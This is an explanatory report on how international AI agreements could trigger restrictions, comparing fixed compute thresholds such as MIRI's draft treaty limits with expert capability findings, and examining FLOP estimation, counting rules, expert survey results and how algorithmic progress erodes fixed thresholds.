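# Fixed Technical Triggers and Staff Judgment in an International AI Agency

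## What a trigger does in an international AI agreement

An international agreement that restricts dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems needs triggers, the conditions that put its restrictions into effect. Negotiators can write a measurable condition, called a bright-line trigger, into the treaty. For example, developers must report any training run (the computation that produces a model) above a stated size, or may not release a model that scores above a stated mark on a test. Once a system crosses the line, the legal consequence follows without anyone judging the merits of the case. Alternatively, negotiators can set up an expert agency whose staff examine each system and make a capability finding, a reasoned conclusion about what the system can do and how dangerous that is. Most published proposals start from a measurable line, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten found in *International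 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and many then make further development or release depend on test results.

### Where the talks stand

No international agency has the power to apply either kind of trigger to an AI system. The bodies the United Nations (UN) has created study or discuss AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two that the General Assembly established in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement among states. Even choosing the panel's 40 members required a contested vote, which the UN recorded as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Their signatures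 alone do not give the organization authority over training runs.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts China's models about seven months behind those of the United States, so an agreement that lacked either country would miss much of what it was meant to cover. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account,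 agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps restricts the models themselves, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But even the alert channel needs a trigger of a sort, because officials will have to judge which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

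On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He made the appeal at a summit in Barbados whose organisers had not set out to adopt a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). His successor takes over at the start of 2027.

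A General Assembly committee also approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance, by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. The resolution, which leaves out military uses, goes to the full Assembly in December. The next Global Dialogue is in May 2027. Anyone designing a trigger today therefore works from draft treaties and the record of older agencies in other fields.

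### From measurement to enforcement

The World Health Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons each have a council of member-state representatives that takes political decisions, though its formal name varies (Executive Board, Board of Governors or Executive Council). Each also has a secretariat of permanent international staff, led by a Director-General whom the member states choose. Council members vote as their governments instruct them, but secretariat staff may not take instructions from any government, which is the main reason for giving them technical questions.

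Restricting an AI system under a treaty takes four steps: measuring something, such as the computation used in training or a test score; finding that the measurement brings the system under the treaty; deciding what follows; and enforcing that decision. Enforcement would nearly always fall to a government, because an international agency has no police.

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above a certain number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size). Deciding whether a run breaks the rule then only requires comparing two numbers. The negotiators set the limit when they wrote the treaty, and a Director-General could not make an exception for a model he or she thought harmless. Measuring the run is less straightforward. Scholefield and colleagues record a disagreement over whether to count only pre-training, the first and usually largest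 phase, or to add later refinement and the computation spent on running the model. Whether a model exceeds the limit could depend on which method is used. Inspectors would also have to judge whether two runs were really one, and whether to believe the developer's logs.

Governments also keep nearly all their discretion over enforcement. A government whose leading company has crossed the threshold can still choose not to act, and other governments choose how hard to press it. In Finke's deliberately pessimistic scenario, the great powers face little material penalty for a violation and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A bright-line trigger therefore removes discretion from finding and deciding but leaves much of it in measuring and enforcing.

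Staff exercise discretion at every step of a capability finding, from choosing the tests to weighing the results and drawing a conclusion. The treaty can attach a fixed consequence to that conclusion or leave the consequence to the council. Both arrangements are called expert judgment, but they give the staff very different powers.

A national case from June 2026 gives some idea of how the evidence, the decision and its enforcement can fail to match when there is no fixed trigger. After concern about a reported way around the safeguards on two models, the US government directed their developer, Anthropic, to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it enforced this narrow directive by switching both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that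 the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the directive and how anyone could review it. A fixed trigger would have answered the question about evidence, at least formally, but it would not have made a restriction by nationality easier to enforce.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule's content is fixed beforehand, as in a ban on driving above 90 kilometres an hour. A standard's content is decided case by case, as in a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A bright-line trigger is a rule, and a treaty clause about "unacceptable risk" that staff apply to each model is a standard.

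Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, gave the best-known account of how much work rules and standards require in "Rules versus Standards" (1992). He distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official works out the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the problem thoroughly in advance, while standards take more work to apply, both for the official who decides a case and for the people who must predict the decision.

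Whether a rule or a standard costs less overall depends on how many cases arise. Let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, let *a* and *b* be the costs of applying each of them once, and let *n* be the number of cases. The rule costs less overall when *R* + *na* < *S* + *nb*, or *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*b* − *a*). If the rule costs 50 units more to write and saves 2 units per case, the two cost the same at 25 cases, and the rule costs less beyond that. The cases also have to be similar, or the investigation done before writing the rule will not apply to many of them.

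Applied to AI, this argument favours a rule in some cases and a standard in others. Large training runs that resemble earlier ones suit a rule, and a company about to commit a great deal of money to a run has good reason to want the answer first. The most capable new models are few, and each may differ from the last in the respects that matter, which favours a standard. If changes in the technology make the line outdated, negotiators have to redraft it, so the relevant *n* is the number of cases that arise before the next redrafting. Kaplow mostly had in mind courts that judge past conduct, whereas an AI agency could rule on a system before its release. That would remove some of the uncertainty of a standard, but the company would have to wait for the ruling.

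Kaplow warned against treating rules as inherently crude. A rule can have any number of clauses and exceptions, and a detailed rule may fit its purpose better than a standard that officials apply roughly. But drafting a detailed and accurate rule for AI requires knowing in advance what distinguishes a dangerous system, and nobody yet knows this well. Finke finds a related problem in asking which conditions should allow states to relax a limit on AI. Conditions that all parties can check without ambiguity tend to be less accurate, because progress in safety research is hard to assess precisely.

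One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review would prohibit any model trained with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. The second is surely closer to what its drafters care about, but someone has to decide what is adequate. Finke argues that if an expert council decides, states may disagree with it about which risks count and how cautious to be, may see its role as a limit on their sovereignty, and may decline to join. A FLOP limit also constrains sovereignty, but a government can see how much it is giving up before it signs.

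### False alarms and misses

Any trigger will sometimes restrict a harmless system and sometimes leave a dangerous one unrestricted. When the trigger is a threshold on a single measured quantity, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A respondent to a 2024 public consultation said that a low FLOP limit would cover too many models, while a high one would become "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk". Staff who look at more evidence can in principle reduce both kinds of error, though they may also introduce errors of their own.

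The tolerable rates of false alarms and misses depend on what the trigger requires. Crossing a line might oblige a developer to report a training run, submit the model for testing, pause work, or stop for good. If *p* is the probability that a system is dangerous, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss, acting is worthwhile when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). As an invented example, suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm. If a needless report does 1 unit, reporting is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.1%. If a needless pause does 100 units, pausing is worthwhile above about 9%. People who think a miss could be an existential catastrophe will want a far larger *M*, which lowers the probability needed to justify every measure, including prohibition.

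Dangerous systems are probably a small minority, so even a fairly accurate trigger can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and a trigger catches 9 of them but also flags one in ten of the harmless runs. It flags 108 runs, 99 of them harmless. That is acceptable if a flag only leads to a request for a report or a round of tests, because the next stage will clear most of the 99, but it would be very hard to defend as a ground for prohibition. The trigger also misses one dangerous run, which no later stage will catch if only flagged runs are tested. A reporting trigger should therefore flag runs liberally, and the accuracy required should rise with the severity of the measure.

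Tests of dangerous capabilities are similarly lopsided. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. Such a test produces few misses but many false alarms, so it is better suited to starting an inquiry than to ending one. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in the same review, would require developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Under a treaty with that rule, doubt would count against the model, leading to more false alarms but fewer misses.

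### What experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest record of expert opinion on these questions, though its data are now two years old. The researchers invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to respond to 98 statements. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them took part, though not all answered every question. A public consultation that opened in late July drew 45 more participants. Nearly a third of the experts who gave a location lived in the United States. The questionnaire did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea at all, and the researchers concede that this may have suggested they were.

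Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed most strongly that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and, more mildly, letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels of many stakeholders (1.08). Finke, reasoning about what signatory states would want, ranks verifiability below accuracy and sovereignty. The survey did not offer accuracy as an option, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that experts and governments could want different things from a trigger.

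The survey distinguished compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which a duty or prohibition applies) from capability thresholds, which pair what a model can do with the safeguards it would need. It used "red lines" for capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Support for strong measures varied accordingly:

| If a developer crosses a… | Notify an independent public body | Notify the government | Do further safety work | Pause |
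|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.97 (risk assessment) | not asked |
| Capability threshold | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.23 (added safeguards) | 0.83 (if safeguards fall short) |
| Red line | 1.35 | 1.26 | not asked | 1.27 |

Respondents' average rating was 0.00 on whether a risk estimate above a set level should automatically bar a model from release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable methods for estimating risk at present. Respondents were thus fairly comfortable with using a threshold to start scrutiny, but had no settled view on using one to make the final decision.

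The statement that some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute had the widest spread of answers of the survey's 98 statements, and it averaged only 0.28. Respondents broadly agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against (−0.17) the more modest proposal to use compute to select systems for closer examination, while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that examination, which may explain part of the gap. Supporters in the consultation valued a number that outsiders can check, and critics replied that developers can game it and that better training methods will soon make it out of date.

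## Compute thresholds as automatic triggers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty by MIRI researchers that relies heavily on compute thresholds. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP.

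### From declaration to consequence

If a company in a member state plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the government must report it to the agency's technical staff before it starts, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the facility, must each approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

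If the company had planned 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the run would not have been allowed. A government that discovers an undeclared run above the limits must halt and report it.

The upper threshold is a full bright-line trigger, while the lower one only determines who has to ask permission. However, the agency can authorise runs above the upper threshold for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology if the Director-General considers them safe. The United States and China can each veto this. The Director-General can also change the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency, and so has more discretion than under a plain FLOP limit.

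### Estimating the size of a run

There are two usual ways to estimate training compute, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out both. The first uses the design of the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in use at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six.

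The second estimate uses the hardware:

*C* = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If they ran for 70 days, or 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the second formula gives about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

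The two results agree this closely partly because the assumed duration and utilisation were convenient. An inspector who knew only the number of chips, and allowed for two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation, could estimate the run's compute at anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware estimate is therefore only as accurate as the logs of chip use it relies on. But these logs are usually less sensitive than a model's design and data, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation.

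For 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the estimates were 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁵, the mean would be 0.95 × 10²⁵, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵ even though one estimate is above it.

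A more detailed version of the first formula puts Llama 3.1 405B at 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% higher than the simple version. A limit of 4 × 10²⁵ would ban the model under the detailed version and permit it under the simple one. Erben and colleagues think errors of this size matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That seems right for most runs, but not when a developer plans a run to stop just short of the limit, so a treaty would have to specify which formula it uses.

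### Where the proposals put the threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in four draft agreements. The table adds three domestic thresholds and shows what each would mean for a new training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Draft or law | Ban above (FLOP) | Other duties above (FLOP) | New run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (post-training: 10²³) | 10²²: approval and monitoring | Banned |
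| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵: licence | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵: licence | Needs a licence |
| European Union AI Act | None | 10²⁵: notification, evaluation and risk management | Those duties apply |
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | None | 10²⁶: transparency and incident reporting | Not covered |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) | None | 10²⁶: reporting | Not covered |

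The limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000. This reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute a dangerous system would need, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats that uncertainty as the main reason for caution. MIRI considers missing a dangerous system far worse than restricting a safe one, so it set its limit below the compute used to train the largest existing models, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. A run of that size would have cost around a million dollars.

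MIRI also assumed that the treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, and that training methods would improve in that time, so the same amount of compute would produce more capable models. It set the threshold below the compute used for the largest models partly to allow for this. MIRI still calls its choice a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to build superintelligence with the methods and data available before the treaty.

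The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, but think governments could stop large modifications to them.

The 10²² FLOP threshold is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. A companion rule requires any cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most allowed outside such a facility, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and 730 days to reach 10²⁴. These figures assume that the chips always run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 18 days and five years.

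The bans with higher thresholds leave more room for models like today's. The proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would let a developer repeat Meta's 2024 run with a licence. They also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in Miotti's draft and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's. At the speed limit, a system would take just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under Miotti's draft and about four months under Aguirre's. Combining a speed limit with a ban gives other governments time to notice a violation. The ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same point as the European Union's threshold, though crossing the EU's threshold has far lighter consequences.

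The European threshold was chosen for a different reason, which Erben and colleagues think was to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the time. Models that cross it, at 10²⁵, are presumed to pose systemic risk, and the resulting duties have applied since August 2025. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would cover too many older models for regulators to examine properly. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 or so most advanced models. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, so even 10²⁶ might soon cover too many.

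Erben and colleagues derive their compute threshold largely from how many models a regulator can examine, while MIRI derives its threshold from how dangerous a model might be. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between these approaches before they could usefully debate how high to set the threshold.

### Why choose compute

Scher and colleagues at MIRI "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system" rather than on compute. Their difficulty is that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous only after it exists, when it may be impossible to contain.

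Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully, and a model's compute can be estimated before its capabilities can be tested. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should first notify the regulator three to four weeks before training begins, once it has allocated its chips. A developer is also unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident, but could easily cross a capability threshold that way.

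Outsiders can check compute, at least in part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a company renting out chips can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. It adds that compute is hard to cheat on, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer who wants to stay below a test score may be able to lower the score without making the model much less capable.

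All this applies to chips that inspectors know about. Hidden chips are harder to monitor, and how much harder depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody has tried to conceal them. A site with 1,000 is harder to identify because its cooling equipment is much like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in about a month, while 10,000 would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. The lower limit is more cautious but much harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges this and decided not to give it much weight.

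The third argument for compute is that people argue less about a number than about a phrase such as "unacceptable risk". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty is a good precedent for agreeing on a number, but a weaker one for avoiding disputes. Both sides knew the limit, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it, and seismologists disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's yield from the tremors it caused.

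### What counts towards the total

The same could happen with FLOP, because a modern training run involves many computations that may or may not count as training. Erben and colleagues propose, as a general rule, counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Under their proposal, developers need not track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total.

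The choice of rule can greatly change a training run's compute total. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, so including the search makes the run more than 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would include it because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them. The same question now applies to language models, which developers train in partly similar ways by having the model generate attempts and learn from the results.

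Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues, who advise on the EU AI Act, would leave out the compute used to generate it, because developers can reuse the text for other models and auditors can rarely tell where it came from. But the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", raises a related problem. Under the proposed rule, the compute used to train the teacher never counts towards the student's total. The compute used to run the teacher counts if the teacher supplies signals during the student's training, but not if it writes a reusable set of texts beforehand. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is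 nearly as capable as its teacher but stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. European regulators could still use other evidence to classify such a model as posing systemic risk. MIRI's inspectors could refuse to approve it if the run exceeded 10²² FLOP, but they would be using their judgment, since the run would be below the threshold for the ban.

Expert advice on whether to count fine-tuning (usually a short additional round of training for a particular purpose) toward a compute threshold changed within about a year. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the compute and rarely more than 14%, and because outside companies might fine-tune the same model many times. In 2025 Heim co-wrote the European study, which recommended counting all computation that directly updates the parameters. By then DeepSeek had spent roughly 20% of the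 compute for its R1 model on post-training. Erben and colleagues say their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. A counting rule in a treaty could therefore become outdated as quickly as the threshold itself.

MIRI's draft also leaves a gap for repeated fine-tuning. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to a post-training run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training specifies whether successive runs on one model are added together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each fall under the limit, although they total 9 × 10²³. Each run would need approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones, but that would again depend on their judgment.

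Low-precision arithmetic can also reduce the count. Chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and some experimental designs use only about one bit. For one such design, BitNet, Erben and colleagues calculate from its energy use that the 6 in the first formula could fall to 0.16. A run that would normally count as 10²⁵ FLOP would then count as less than 3 × 10²³. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations that the chips actually perform. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, which should remove most of the reduction.

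Finally, developers can combine models from separate runs. Suppose a company trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each. If it averages their parameters into a single model, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute from all ten runs, giving 10²⁶. If it uses the ten as specialised parts of a larger model, they would count only the largest run, giving 10²⁵. They admit that the second rule could help a developer hide compute, but they had seen no sign of this.

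Negotiators could settle all these cases in an annex, but somebody would still have to classify techniques developed later. In MIRI's draft, the agency's staff propose changes to the technical definitions, and the United States and China can each veto any change. Staff would therefore have considerable power over a trigger that is meant to be automatic.

### Does compute track risk?

Even a perfectly measured threshold is of little use if compute has little to do with danger. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the language model company Cohere at the time, raises this objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concludes that compute thresholds as then implemented were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate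 how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also notes that no model then in use met the threshold in the US executive order, so regulators were preparing for hypothetical future models and neglecting the harms of existing ones.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, argues that compute does not determine capability and that capability does not determine risk. Capability also depends on better data, better model designs and improvements after pre-training, and risk depends heavily on where and how people use a model. As evidence for the first claim, the paper lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

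This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by their number of parameters, not by training compute. By the usual formula, a model with a twentieth of the parameters uses just as much compute if its developer trains it on 20 times as much text. The broader point still holds, though. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a developer can make a model below the threshold perform like one above it by spending more compute each time the model runs. A threshold that took this into account would have to depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

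Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges what a compute threshold is for. They concede much of her argument and call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to mean fewer errors in predicting text, which tends to mean greater capability, which tends to mean greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They defend compute thresholds on the grounds that no better measure is available early enough. Risk estimates and capability tests are more informative, but nobody can apply them to a model that does not exist yet. So they would use compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should look at, and generally base restrictions on later tests.

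*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about requirements to register models, where a badly set threshold only means extra paperwork for some companies. It accepts that substantive limits on how companies release models would need careful analysis of costs and benefits, and criteria that regulators can adapt.

How far they disagree therefore depends mostly on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Hooker's objection has limited force against a duty to report but much more against a ban, and Heim and Koessler largely agree with her about bans. They accept that compute can justify some precautions, provided regulators can lift them if later tests show they were unnecessary. MIRI's ban would not meet that condition, because there would be no model to test.

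MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and limit monitored runs to methods on the approved list. If methods stopped improving, compute would be a much better predictor of what a model could do. This reply is coherent, but it makes the ban depend on governments' ability to stop research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre. A treaty that adopted the 10²⁴ limit without the research restrictions would use compute for a purpose that even the leading defenders of compute thresholds do not recommend.

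## How algorithmic progress erodes a fixed compute threshold

A compute threshold limits the computation in a training run, but developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, which reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. It makes a fixed limit more permissive every year without anyone amending the treaty.

Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A capability that took *C* FLOP at the start will, after *t* years, take

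*C* / *g*ᵗ

The table starts from a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty comes into force.

| Yearly factor *g* | FLOP needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²² | 10 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

All four rates come from published estimates. At the slowest rate, a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would still cover the dangerous run after two years, but would stop covering it about a month later. At the fastest rate, the run would after two years fall below even the 10²² FLOP threshold at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft treaty.

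*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two resulting problems. Developers in monitored data centres could train the dangerous model legally until somebody lowered the limit. Others could eventually train it on clusters too small to monitor, where a lower limit would not stop them.

Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out the most advanced models of the day, which would have to rise over time. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If their threshold started at 10²⁵ FLOP and followed that trend, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. From the same starting point, a threshold guarding against a fixed capability would have fallen to 1.1 × 10²⁴ even at the slowest rate in the table, so one number cannot serve both purposes for long.

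### Why the estimates differ

The rate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used data on language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how a model's ability to predict text depends on its size, training data and date. They considered only pre-training. In a 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data, so even the best-known figure is very uncertain.

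Epoch's December 2025 estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also reflects mostly pre-training but measures capability differently. The paper puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point on it. Its main method gave a factor of 6 a year, with an interval of 2 to 50 across different families of models, and another regression gave 20. A more direct check, using models that had matched earlier ones with less compute, gave a central figure of 10 and a range of 2 to 400.

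The rates of 16 and 60 both come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The author grouped models by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate across levels was 16× a year. An average weighted by his own judgment of each level was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×. Overall, he expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

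That analysis measures catch-up, meaning how soon others can match a capability with less compute than the first developer used. Followers have advantages because they know the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much algorithmic improvements help a developer surpass every existing model, is much harder to observe and could be slower or faster than catch-up.

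The relevant rate depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If an existing model can help a novice make a biological weapon, catch-up determines how soon other people can train an equivalent below the threshold, so the higher rates apply. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built, so there is no model to copy. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities but doesn't give access to higher ones. Applying a rate of 60 to MIRI's treaty would therefore probably overstate the erosion.

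In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic also said that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the catch-up result because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both models, the estimate fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. The critic's own forecast, for one high score over the year to September 2026, implied a factor of about 13.

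In the 2026 essay, Ho raises his estimate of the yearly factor to about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and warns readers not to put much trust in the exact number. He also concedes that one of his earlier papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. If the dangerous run initially needs 10²⁵ FLOP, his interval implies that it would need between 4 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. Negotiators could not use so wide a range to set a timetable for lowering the threshold with much confidence.

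*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer, lower estimate of about 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. It mostly concerns the compute needed to run a model, which Tadepalli's primary source infers from the falling prices of openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. He pools this with three estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three sources that all arrive at 3 to 4 a year, but argues that the accounts behind these similar figures are quite different. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the sources also relies on the prices of open models and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

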